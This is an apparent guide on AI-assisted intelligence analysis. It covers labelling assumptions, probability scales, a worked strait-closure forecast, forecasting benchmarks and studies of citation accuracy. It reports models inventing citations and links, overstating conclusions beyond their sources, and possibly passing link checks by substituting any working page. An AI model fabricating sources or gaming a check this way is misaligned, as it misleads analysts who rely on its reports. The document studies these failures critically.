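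OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by who may override them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which covers an earlier edition, lists "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as guidelines, the weakest rank. "Assume an objective point of view" ranks higher, but users can still override it. In the October edition, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises that customising its products will never override anything above the guideline level. If the ranks haven't changed, that promise doesn't cover the two rules most relevant to labelling. The rule on assumptions also seems to be about guesses at what the user wants, such as which strait a question refers to, rather than the premises of a forecast, since it is paired with asking clarifying questions.

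In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the models to express neither more nor less confidence than they have and to admit when they don't know something. On contested political questions, it asks them by default to give balanced information in neutral terms and to keep their opinions to themselves, as most professionals do with the public.

An analyst who wants facts, assumptions and judgments labelled should ask for this explicitly, because a model's defaults cover only part of it. A model can follow its rules on uncertainty by writing that Norland will "probably" close the strait, yet not reveal that this estimate depends on three assumptions. A model that avoids giving political opinions may also hold back on forecasts, listing the considerations on each side without reaching a judgment. Asking for a labelled judgment makes it clear that the analyst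 wants a conclusion, not a political opinion.

### How labels go wrong

Writers most often overdo marking by labelling every sentence. This is manageable in a ten-sentence memo, but in a twenty-page assessment readers stop noticing the labels, and the three assumptions that matter get lost among trivial ones, such as that the navigation warning is genuine. Wording can replace most of the labels. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition*, which urges US Army intelligence to adopt analytic standards, calls for consistent "signaling language" that tells readers what type of information they are reading. "We judge" and "we assume" do this without interrupting the text, and a sentence with a source link and neither phrase can count as a reported fact. The full set of labels can stay in the working table, and the finished text needs explicit labels only for assumptions that support a main judgment.

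A single word can also contain an assumption, which a procedure that labels whole statements will miss. If the first sentence of the strait memo said that Norland's navy had "retaliated" by moving six ships, it would still look like a reported fact, but it would assume that Teland had acted first and that Norland was responding. *Identifying Assumptions* gives "clearly" and "obviously" as warning signs, because writers often use them in place of an argument. Metaphors are harder to spot, and *Principles of Intelligence Analysis* (2021) advises analysts to watch for unrecognised ones in their own reasoning and in their customers'. A writer who says that Norland is "tightening its grip" on the strait is assuming that the ships, the warning and the law belong to one plan. A model can help by rewriting each reported fact in the plainest words the source allows, and anything the rewrite removes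 then needs its own label.

The question put to a model can itself contain an assumption. The Defense Intelligence Agency's primer gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a badly framed question, because it presupposes that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A model asked "When will Norland close the strait?" may give a date and carefully label everything in its answer except the assumption that Norland will close the strait. The analyst should ask whether Norland will close it.

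Sometimes a writer labels an assumption accurately but uses the label to avoid an argument. If the memo listed "Norland intends to close the strait" as an assumption, the final judgment would follow easily, but only because the writer had assumed the answer to the hardest part of the question. An assumption that nearly restates the conclusion needs to be treated as a judgment, with its own evidence and reasoning.

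Labels can also make a weak claim look as though someone has examined it. "Key assumption: the navy can sustain patrols" sounds more considered than the same claim without a label, even if nobody has checked it. Vink and colleagues warn that a coherent argument structure gives people something to examine but doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. Artner and colleagues make a similar point about structured techniques in general, which they think are unlikely to help once they become "box-checking exercises". The risk is greater with a model, because it can produce a plausible reason for any assumption as easily as it produces the label. A reason should therefore count only if it cites a passage or names something the analyst can look up, which for the navy's patrols might be the number of days the same ships stayed at sea last summer. Assumptions without such a reason should be marked "not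 checked".

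## Supporting a conclusion that no source states

The strait memo's main judgment, that Norland will probably close the strait to Teland's shipping, now has a label and a list of supporting statements but still no citation. A model with a search tool could easily find a page to cite, such as a think tank's prediction of a closure. But that page would show only what its author believes, like the think tank's view of the vacuum pumps.

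No source can report a government's intentions or its next move as fact, so a better source wouldn't solve the problem. Even a leaked order to close the strait would show only that someone had drafted a plan, and governments draft many plans they never use.

Someone else's forecast can still be useful evidence if its author has a good record or has seen something the analyst hasn't. But if the think tank worked from the same satellite report as the memo, citing its forecast counts the same six ships twice.

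The memo can show its reasoning: the cited premises, the inference from them, the likelihood of the conclusion, the analyst's confidence, and what would change the analyst's view. Citations cover only the premises. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of models' forecasts, shows how much the rest can vary. A model judge scored several aspects of the reasoning behind each forecast, each out of 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same average for extracting evidence and differed by only 0.12 on their use of sources, but by 0.95 on how they combined the evidence into an argument.

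### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is an estimate of how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the basis for that estimate is. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and anyone can say so with high confidence. An analyst might give a 50 percent chance that the strait will close, but with low confidence, because one phone call from Norland's capital could change the estimate completely.

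ODNI's Directive 203 requires analysts who express likelihood in words to use one of two fixed sets of terms, which the table lists together. The British scale comes from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), which calls it the Probability Yardstick.

| Directive 203 | Range | UK yardstick | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
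| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

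The American and British scales can give the same probability different names. A 40 percent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, so a model that summarises reports from both countries should convert the terms or say which scale each report uses. The American ranges meet at their edges, so 55 percent falls into two of them. The British ranges have gaps, so no term covers 52 percent.

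The British guidance recommends words over numbers so that readers don't take a judgment as more precise than it is. It also warns against sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgment without making clear what it is. Language models often write such sentences. A prompt that includes one of the scales and rules out "could", "may" and "might" for forecasts forces the model to state how likely an event is.

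Both governments ask analysts to state confidence separately from likelihood. Directive 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two, but the directive doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. A National Intelligence University research paper, written in 2019 and released in 2024, reports that American agencies disagree about the criteria and seem to choose "moderate" by default. The UK government gives its analysts an evaluation tool with three categories: the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject.

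Confidence also limits how extreme a likelihood can sensibly be. In an example from the National Intelligence University, an analyst could plausibly write that one invented country, Sylvania, will probably invade another, Freedonia, tomorrow, and have moderate confidence in that judgment. Calling the invasion almost certain while admitting low confidence would make no sense, because a weak basis can't justify near certainty.

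### The strait memo in numbers

The memo says "probably", which on either scale means at least 55 percent. Whether it has earned the word depends on its three assumptions. Suppose the analyst gives a probability of 0.8 that the leadership accepts the lost trade, 0.7 that the navy can sustain patrols, and 0.9 that no outside navy will escort ships. If the three are independent, meaning that learning about one says nothing about the others, the chance that all of them are true is:

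0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504

Each assumption looks fairly safe, but together they are barely better than a coin toss. Suppose also that the chance of closure is 0.9 if all three are true and 0.2 if any of them fails. The overall chance is then:

(0.9 × 0.504) + (0.2 × 0.496) ≈ 0.55

This is on the border between "roughly even chance" and "likely", so "probably" is just about defensible.

The assumptions may well be related. A leadership that is willing to lose trade has probably also paid for long patrols. Suppose the navy can sustain patrols with probability 0.8 if the leadership accepts the loss and 0.3 if it doesn't, which still averages 0.7. The chance that all three assumptions are true then rises to 0.576. One assumption can also make another less likely, since a navy that can patrol for months gives other countries more reason to send escorts. If the chance of no escorts is 0.86 when the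 navy can sustain patrols, and correspondingly higher when it can't, the chance that all three are true is 0.48. The table includes both cases and the most extreme values that the analyst's three numbers allow.

| Relation between the assumptions | All three true | Closure | Directive 203 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never more than one fails | 0.40 | 0.48 | Roughly even chance |
| Sustained patrols attract escorts | 0.48 | 0.54 | Roughly even chance |
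| Independent | 0.50 | 0.55 | Border |
| A willing leadership pays for patrols | 0.58 | 0.60 | Likely |
| Failures overlap as much as possible | 0.70 | 0.69 | Likely |

The analyst's estimates for the individual assumptions are the same in every row, but the result ranges from 0.48 to 0.69. A memo that lists its assumptions should therefore also say whether they are likely to fail together.

We can use the same arithmetic to decide which assumption to check first. If the assumptions are independent, confirming that the navy can sustain patrols raises the chance of closure to about 0.70, compared with 0.64 for confirming that the leadership accepts the loss and 0.59 for ruling out escorts. If any one assumption fails, the chance falls to 0.20. The patrols are therefore the best assumption to investigate. They are also the easiest, because ships at sea leave records, unlike a leadership's tolerance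 for losses.

The weakest number may be the 0.9, because it must account for the possibility that the deployment is just an exercise, as the ministry says. An analyst who gives that possibility one chance in five would find it hard to justify 0.9, since exercises rarely end in a closure. If the figure drops to 0.8, the overall result is 0.50 and the analyst can no longer write "probably".

All of these inputs are guesses. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, by someone who has written and edited thousands of assessments, says that very few of them used the Directive 203 framework and argues that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. That is a fair objection to reporting 0.5528. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows which guess the conclusion depends on, and a reader who would put the patrols at 0.5 can work out a different answer. The memo's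 ending could now read:

> We estimate about a 55 percent chance that Norland will close the strait to Teland's shipping by 2 August, which is on the border between "a roughly even chance" and "likely". This assumes that the leadership accepts the lost trade, that the navy can sustain patrols, and that no outside navy will escort ships. We have low confidence in this estimate because we have no evidence of what losses the leadership would accept and have not checked the navy's endurance. We would raise the estimate to about 70 percent if we had proof that the navy can sustain patrols, and lower it to about 20 percent if a large outside navy announced escorts.

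A model can do this multiplication easily, but the numbers it supplies may be inconsistent. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on the rule used above, that the overall probability must equal the weighted sum of its cases, and asked for each part in a separate conversation. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12 on the log-odds scale, or about 2 and 3 percentage points near the middle of the range. Longer reasoning wasn't associated with greater consistency. The questions concerned short records such as inspection logs, which are far tidier than the evidence in a crisis.

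Other results are less encouraging. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models about events based on stock returns and calculated how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against their answers. The answers were substantially inconsistent, and adding irrelevant details could make the inconsistency ten times worse. The memo's figures of 0.9 and 0.2 are also conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one thing is if another is true. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

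An analyst can use Potash's method as a quick check. In separate conversations, the analyst asks the model for the chance of closure, the chance that all three assumptions hold, the chance of closure if they all hold, and the chance of closure if at least one fails. If the direct answer is 0.75 but the other three answers combine to give 0.55, the model has either made an error or used a consideration that the memo leaves out. Matching numbers don't show that the estimate is right, since bad guesses can be consistent with each other.

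### How models and people read probability words

Once a model has estimated a probability, it usually reports it as a word, and readers infer their own number from that word. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign numbers to eleven expressions of probability and compared the answers with averages from older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them higher values. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. So a model's "unlikely" may stand for a higher probability than the reader infers.

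Petridis and colleagues write in their abstract that this upward shift is systematic for negative words such as "unlikely". But their results also show a shift for positive words, and the extra shift for negative words averaged only about 2 points, which they call suggestive.

They also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Llama 3 8B missed by 27.7, which is worse than answering 50 every time. In the strait memo, even a 4.5-point error is enough to change the term. The models had no official scale to follow, and giving them one would probably help.

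Human readers aren't consistent either. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, cites experiments in which people took the same word to mean a higher probability when the event was more common or, among equally common events, when the consequences were more severe. An "unlikely" war may therefore sound more probable than an "unlikely" trade deal. Printing the percentage beside the word, as the revised memo does, removes most of this ambiguity.

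Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested whether models express more doubt in words when their answers are wrong than when they are right. They had models answer questions in mathematics, science and medicine, then converted the words of doubt to numbers using a table of how people interpret them. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, the words distinguished wrong answers from right ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics. The questions had known answers, so the result may not carry over to forecasts.

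Duan and colleagues then measured how reliable each word was by checking how often answers containing it were correct. An organisation with enough old assessments can similarly collect every dated forecast its model called "likely" and count how many came true. If only 40 percent did, readers need that figure more than the official definition of "likely".

### Forecasting accuracy as a rival test

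That suggestion leads to an objection to the whole approach. If forecasts can be scored against what happens, an organisation could ignore the reasoning and use the model that is right most often. Experts can argue for years about whether an argument is sound, but it will be clear on 2 August whether the strait has been closed to Teland's ships.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one analyst gives closure a 0.55 chance and another gives it 0.9.

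| Forecast | Score if the strait closes | Score if it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | (0.55 − 1)² ≈ 0.20 | (0.55 − 0)² ≈ 0.30 |
| 0.9 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that the score gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. An analyst who thinks the chance is 0.55 can expect a score of about 0.25 by saying so and 0.37 by claiming 0.9.

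AI systems have improved quickly on this test. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* still ranked superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, above every model on its ForecastBench test. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

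The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with superforecasters. It last collected their predictions in 2024, so the comparison needs a statistical adjustment for the different questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that when many systems enter every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the point is sound. A new round with superforecasters is due this autumn.

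The leading systems search for news and often combine several models. An ordinary chatbot answering from memory does much worse. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models questions from the betting site Polymarket, with no search tool. On about 1,500 questions settled from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Using the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the probability for every question would have scored 0.216.

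Only 34 of those questions were about geopolitics. On them, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, a difference probably due more to the small sample than to the models. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 well calibrated on geopolitics, meaning that events they gave a 70 percent chance happened about 70 percent of the time. These results don't give an analyst a reliable measure of how good today's models are at questions like the one about the strait.

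A model can also score well without reasoning well. Its training data may include the outcomes it is asked to forecast. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), GPT-5.4 appeared to get 69.2 percent of forecasts right without searching, but its accuracy fell to 52.7 percent once the researchers removed questions that began before its training data ended. The choice of questions can also produce a good score. If only 5 percent of naval standoffs end in a closure, a model that forecasts 5 percent every time will score 0.0475, an excellent result, without using any information about the individual standoffs. Comparing a model's score with that of a constant forecast, as Li and colleagues did, exposes this problem.

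Even genuine forecasts can be right for unsupported reasons. A model that misread the ministry's press statement as a threat could predict a closure and be right. *WorldReasoner* scored forecasts separately for their outcome, evidence and reasoning, and found that correctness was only loosely connected to good grounding. The wrong forecasts of one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sometimes cited more relevant sources than its correct ones, so a well-sourced memo isn't necessarily accurate. A long memo isn't necessarily accurate either, and the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) gives a similar warning about the length of a model's explanation.

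Many geopolitical judgments can't be scored. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, followed models through the first days of the 2026 war in the Middle East and point out that the answer to some questions was "not yet" rather than "no". The strait memo avoids that problem by setting a deadline, but we may never find out whether the judgment that the deployment is preparation for stopping Teland's ships was right. If Norland's ships go home in August, Norland may have planned a closure and changed its mind, or it may only have been holding an exercise. A forecast can also look worse because somebody acted on it, as would happen if the memo persuaded an outside navy to send escorts and the strait stayed open.

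Scores also come too late for the decision. The officers preparing to board the Chinese ship had to judge the report before anyone opened a container. If someone had measured the chatbot's past accuracy, the officers could have used it to decide how much to trust such reports in general, but not to find out that no source identified this cargo.

A model's track record still helps an analyst decide how much weight to give its estimates, and it can show that the analyst has missed something. If a system with a strong record on similar questions puts the chance of the closure at 20 percent and the memo puts it at 55, the analyst should ask the system how likely each of the three assumptions is, then look for evidence on the assumption where its estimate differs most from the memo's. If the analyst finds none, the memo should report both numbers and attribute the lower one to the system.

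## Checking whether the cited pages support the claims

The strait memo's estimate of a 55 percent chance depends on three assumptions, but also on six statements with links. If the law of 12 May doesn't let the navy stop foreign ships, the estimate rests on a mistake, however careful the arithmetic. Someone has to check the links, and the checks get harder as they go:

1. The source exists.
2. The link opens.
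3. The page is on the subject.
4. The passage supports the exact statement.

A program can do the first two checks in seconds, and a person can do the third by glancing at the page. The fourth requires comparing the passage with the sentence closely, because "Teland's imports" and "Teland's seaborne imports" differ by only one word. A reader who clicks a link and finds a page about the strait has made only the first three checks, but may feel that the sentence is confirmed.

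None of the four checks shows whether the source is any good, or whether it influenced the model's answer.

### Invented sources and dead links

When a cited link is dead, the model may have invented it, or a real page may have gone offline. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separates the two cases with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. It counts a dead link as stale if the archive has a copy and as invented if the archive has never had one.

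The researchers tested links from ten systems that had answered research questions in English and Chinese. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of the links were dead and 3 to 13 percent were invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest rates of both. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1 percent of links were dead but only 3.5 percent were invented, so most of its dead links had once worked. For four OpenAI models with ordinary web search, every dead link was missing from the archive, which suggests that the models sometimes made up an address instead of copying one from a search result.

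Rao and colleagues call their rates of invention lower bounds, but their method can also inflate them by counting a real page as invented if the archive never copied it. The archive's coverage is uneven, and a notice on a small country's ministry site is probably more likely to be missing than a story in a large newspaper. An analyst should therefore search for the document by title before concluding that the model invented it. "Access forbidden" errors aren't evidence of invention either, because many sites block automated requests. Rao and colleagues left these links out of their count, and nearly all of those they later tried in a real browser worked.

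The researchers also gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For another 10 to 20 percent of links, the tool couldn't determine whether they worked. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. The experiment measured only whether the final links worked. A model can pass that test by replacing a dead link with any working page, so repaired citations need the fourth check even more than unchanged ones.

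Many documents that analysts cite have a title and a number but no stable link, so checking them means confirming that those details match a real document. *CiteAudit* (2026) is a benchmark for tools that do this with scientific references. It contains 6,475 real and 2,967 fake citations, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*. Some of the fakes were generated by models, and others come from actual papers. They include titles with a word or two changed, made-up author lists and conferences that never took place. Rao and colleagues report that the benchmark's own detection system was right 97 percent of the time on generated cases but 90 percent on real-world ones. A similar fake in a sanctions memo would be a real-looking notice with one wrong digit in its number.

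Even this basic check often doesn't happen. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers and reports a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone.

An automatic detector's accuracy can also be misleading when most references are real. In Naboulsi's experiment, the model judge matched the hand labels on 48 of 50 citations. But 44 of the 50 were real, so labeling every citation real would have matched 44, and the difference is small enough to be chance. The judge's typical mistake was to label a real citation as fabricated.

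### Scoring the strait memo

Researchers usually summarise the fourth check with citation recall and citation precision:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ statements that need a source

citation precision = citations that help to support their statement ÷ all citations

The first draft of the strait memo scores 100 percent on both measures because each of its six links supports the sentence it is attached to. Suppose the analyst then asks a model to tidy the text, and the model returns the six statements with seven citations.

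| Statement after tidying | Cited pages | Fully supported? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The navy moved six patrol ships to Hald on 28 May. | Satellite report | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| On 30 May it warned of live firing in the northern lane until 31 July. | An older navigation warning, about dredging | No | 0 of 1 |
| The defence ministry calls the deployment an exercise. | Press statement; news report that doesn't quote the ministry | Yes | 1 of 2 |
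| A law of 12 May allows the navy to stop and search foreign merchant ships in the strait. | Text of the law | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| About 40 percent of Teland's imports pass through the strait. | Customs data on seaborne imports | No | 1 of 1 |
| Teland bought 6 percent of Norland's exports last year. | Norland's trade data | Yes | 1 of 1 |

Recall is 4 ÷ 6, or 67 percent, and precision is 5 ÷ 7, or 71 percent. All seven links open and lead to pages about the right subject, so they would pass the first three checks.

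The customs data count as helpful because they support part of the sentence, even though the model dropped the word "seaborne". Under a stricter test, in which each cited page must support the whole statement, four of the seven citations would pass, or 57 percent. Published figures for "support" or "citation accuracy" are often based on this stricter test, so comparing them with recall or precision requires checking the definition first.

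A model can raise one score without improving the text. If it deleted the two unhelpful citations, precision would rise to 100 percent, but recall would stay at 67 percent because the live-firing statement would still have no support.

Recall also depends on which statements the judge decides need a source. *DEEPRUBRIC* instructs its judge to require a citation for any concrete factual claim, number, comparison or attribution. The memo's sentence "Its navy can sustain patrols" is an assumption, but it reads like a factual claim. If the judge treats this sentence and the one about the leadership accepting the lost trade as factual claims, recall falls to 4 ÷ 8, or 50 percent. Starting both sentences with "we assume that" makes this less likely.

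### Working links beside unsupported claims

The most detailed comparison of models on these checks is *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), from the PwC group that also tested citation judges. The group gave 14 models a web search tool and research questions from a pool of 130, drawn from two public test sets. Each model wrote a report with citations in Markdown, a plain-text format that marks links with brackets.

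A parser (an ordinary program, not a language model) converted each report into a tree of its parts. It found the citations, whether numbers, footnotes or links in the text, split the prose into sentences and paired each sentence with its citations. Another program then fetched the cited pages, and every pair went through three tests. The first checked whether the link opened. In the other two, a language model judged whether the page was on the same subject as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates.

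| Model | Questions with a cited report | Link works | Page relevant | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
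| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

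For each of the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which the paper calls frontier models, more than 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent of cited pages were relevant. The pages supported between 39 and 77 percent of the cited claims, depending on the model. The gap between relevance and support is clearest for GPT-5.4, which had almost no broken links and 94 percent relevant pages, but support for fewer than half of its cited claims. The three openly available models, Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B, often failed to produce a cited report at all.

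In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how much two of the models could search. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as a single search. The table gives the share of cited claims that their pages supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
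| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude. The paper reports these drops as "62%" and "22%", with an average of 42 percent, but the relative declines were 79 percent for GPT-5.4 and 28 percent for Claude. Links and relevance stayed above 92 percent throughout, so a quick glance would not have revealed the loss of support. Onweller and colleagues think the models had more material than they could combine accurately. This fits the errors in AI-Q, where extracts from single pages were far more reliable than notes that merged several.

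### What the test counts as unsupported

Models may misread fewer than half of their sources despite the low support rates, because the parser applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. A four-sentence paragraph with one link at the end therefore produces four pairs of sentence and source. If the model meant the link only for the last sentence, the other three pairs may fail. This is a real fault, since a reader would face the same ambiguity, but the remedy is to place the links better rather than to read the pages better. If more searching also produced longer paragraphs with fewer links, the parser's rule could explain some of the fall in support.

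The judge also gave a zero when the page contradicted the claim, when the page didn't mention it, and when the judge was unsure. These cases need different fixes, since a contradicted claim has to change but a true claim with the wrong citation only needs the right page. The judge's prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), another benchmark for research reports, separates the cases with the labels "supported", "partial", "contradicted", "insufficient material" and "not cited". A page that couldn't be fetched doesn't count as a contradiction. Its judge also gives separate verdicts on the original citation and on the fact itself, so a good page found later can confirm the fact but doesn't change the verdict on the original citation. An analyst could usefully copy both rules into a checking prompt.

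For the relevance test, the judge saw at most the first 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps two printed pages. The paper doesn't give the limit for the support test. If the same limit applied, a claim taken from page 30 of a sanctions regulation would have failed even if it was accurate.

Onweller and colleagues calibrated the support judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. They don't name the judge or report how often the reviewers agreed with it.

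The samples may have been small. All the rates in the table's second column are multiples of one thirtieth, which fits 30 or 60 questions per model but not 130. The paper gives no citation counts for the tool-call experiment, so Claude's 80.0 and 57.9 percent could be as few as 4 of 5 citations and 11 of 19. With so few citations, a fall of 22 points could easily be chance, although the nearly steady decline over seven settings makes that less likely. GPT-5.4's fall is too large to dismiss as chance.

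The two experiments also gave inconsistent results. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54 percent in the main test, lower than at any search depth in the other experiment, while GPT-5.4 scored 48 percent, higher than at every depth except the shallowest. The questions or settings must have mattered a lot. The questions were general research questions, not ones about a current conflict, where pages change daily and many come from interested parties.

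These problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap between relevance and support, because the gap is very wide and appears in so many models. The ranking of the models and the exact slopes in the second table are much less certain than the gap.

### Later measurements

The companies have released newer models since May, and nobody seems to have run the same three tests on them. Two later studies used other measures.

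In August, Hirsch and colleagues reported citation recall for the three open-source research systems whose errors they traced. AI-Q reached 58.7 percent, MS-Agent 28.5 and TrajectoryKit 7.1. AI-Q's 64.5 percent, mentioned earlier, came from a larger set of questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Hirsch and colleagues compared each claim with the page text saved in the system's log instead of fetching the page again, which avoids blaming a model for a page that has changed or disappeared. Analysts have good reason to keep copies of the pages a model reads for the same purpose.

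In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested newer models for what they call smoothing, a fault that checking citations one by one can miss. A model may read ten pages with mixed findings, cite two that agree and state a firm conclusion that those two pages support but the ten together don't.

The method extracts a report's main conclusions and has two model agents search all the pages the report cites, one for evidence that supports each conclusion and the other for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then sees both sets of evidence, sorted by topic, and scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially stronger than the evidence.

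| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more, across four test sets |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

Smoothing would be especially harmful in geopolitics, where sources often conflict. A model that merges their accounts can easily present disputed claims about the capture of a village or the effect of sanctions as settled. The test is imperfect, however, because an agent told to find objections will usually find some, and a judge must decide how much they matter. The percentages also describe only a report's main conclusions. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited, and they think reading the full documents can reduce smoothing. But Luna had one of the lowest smoothing rates in the table, so how much a model reads is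 clearly not the only factor.

### What DeepTRACE measures

An earlier audit, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), covered more than citations. It based its eight measures on complaints from people who had tried AI search tools. The audit put 303 questions to nine public systems, 168 about debated issues and 135 from experts in various fields, and recorded the results as of 27 August 2025.

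For every answer, they built two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each listed source. One grid marked which sources each statement cited, and the other marked which sources supported it. When a citation doesn't support a statement, comparing the grids shows whether the model cited the wrong page or none of the listed sources supported the statement.

| Measure | What it counts | GPT-5 deep research | YouChat deep research |
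|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Answers to debate questions that give only one side | 54.7% | 63.1% |
| Overconfident answer | One-sided answers in the most confident tone | 15.2% | 19.6% |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help to answer the question | 87.5% | 45.5% |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites | 0.0% | 66.3% |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 12.5% | 74.6% |
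| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to cover all the supported statements | 87.5% | 63.2% |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement | 79.1% | 72.3% |
| Citation thoroughness | Cases of a source supporting a statement that the answer also cites | 87.5% | 83.5% |

YouChat's citations were right 72 percent of the time, but three quarters of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed. A reader who checked only the citations would have greatly overestimated how well its answers were supported.

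Citation thoroughness needs some care in geopolitics because it rewards a model for citing every page that supports a statement, so ten newspapers repeating the same anonymous sources would count as ten good citations. Source necessity would reveal the repetition but would also penalise a second, independent witness. Neither measure distinguishes repetition from independent confirmation. The PwC tests have no counterpart to the one-sidedness measure, so an assessment of the strait that accurately cited only Norland's ministries would pass them all.

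The figures may not be fully reliable. Three of GPT-5's eight scores are exactly 87.5 percent and a fourth is 12.5 percent, an odd coincidence for averages over hundreds of answers. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3 percent in the paper's table but 40.3 percent in its text.

### How often model judges err

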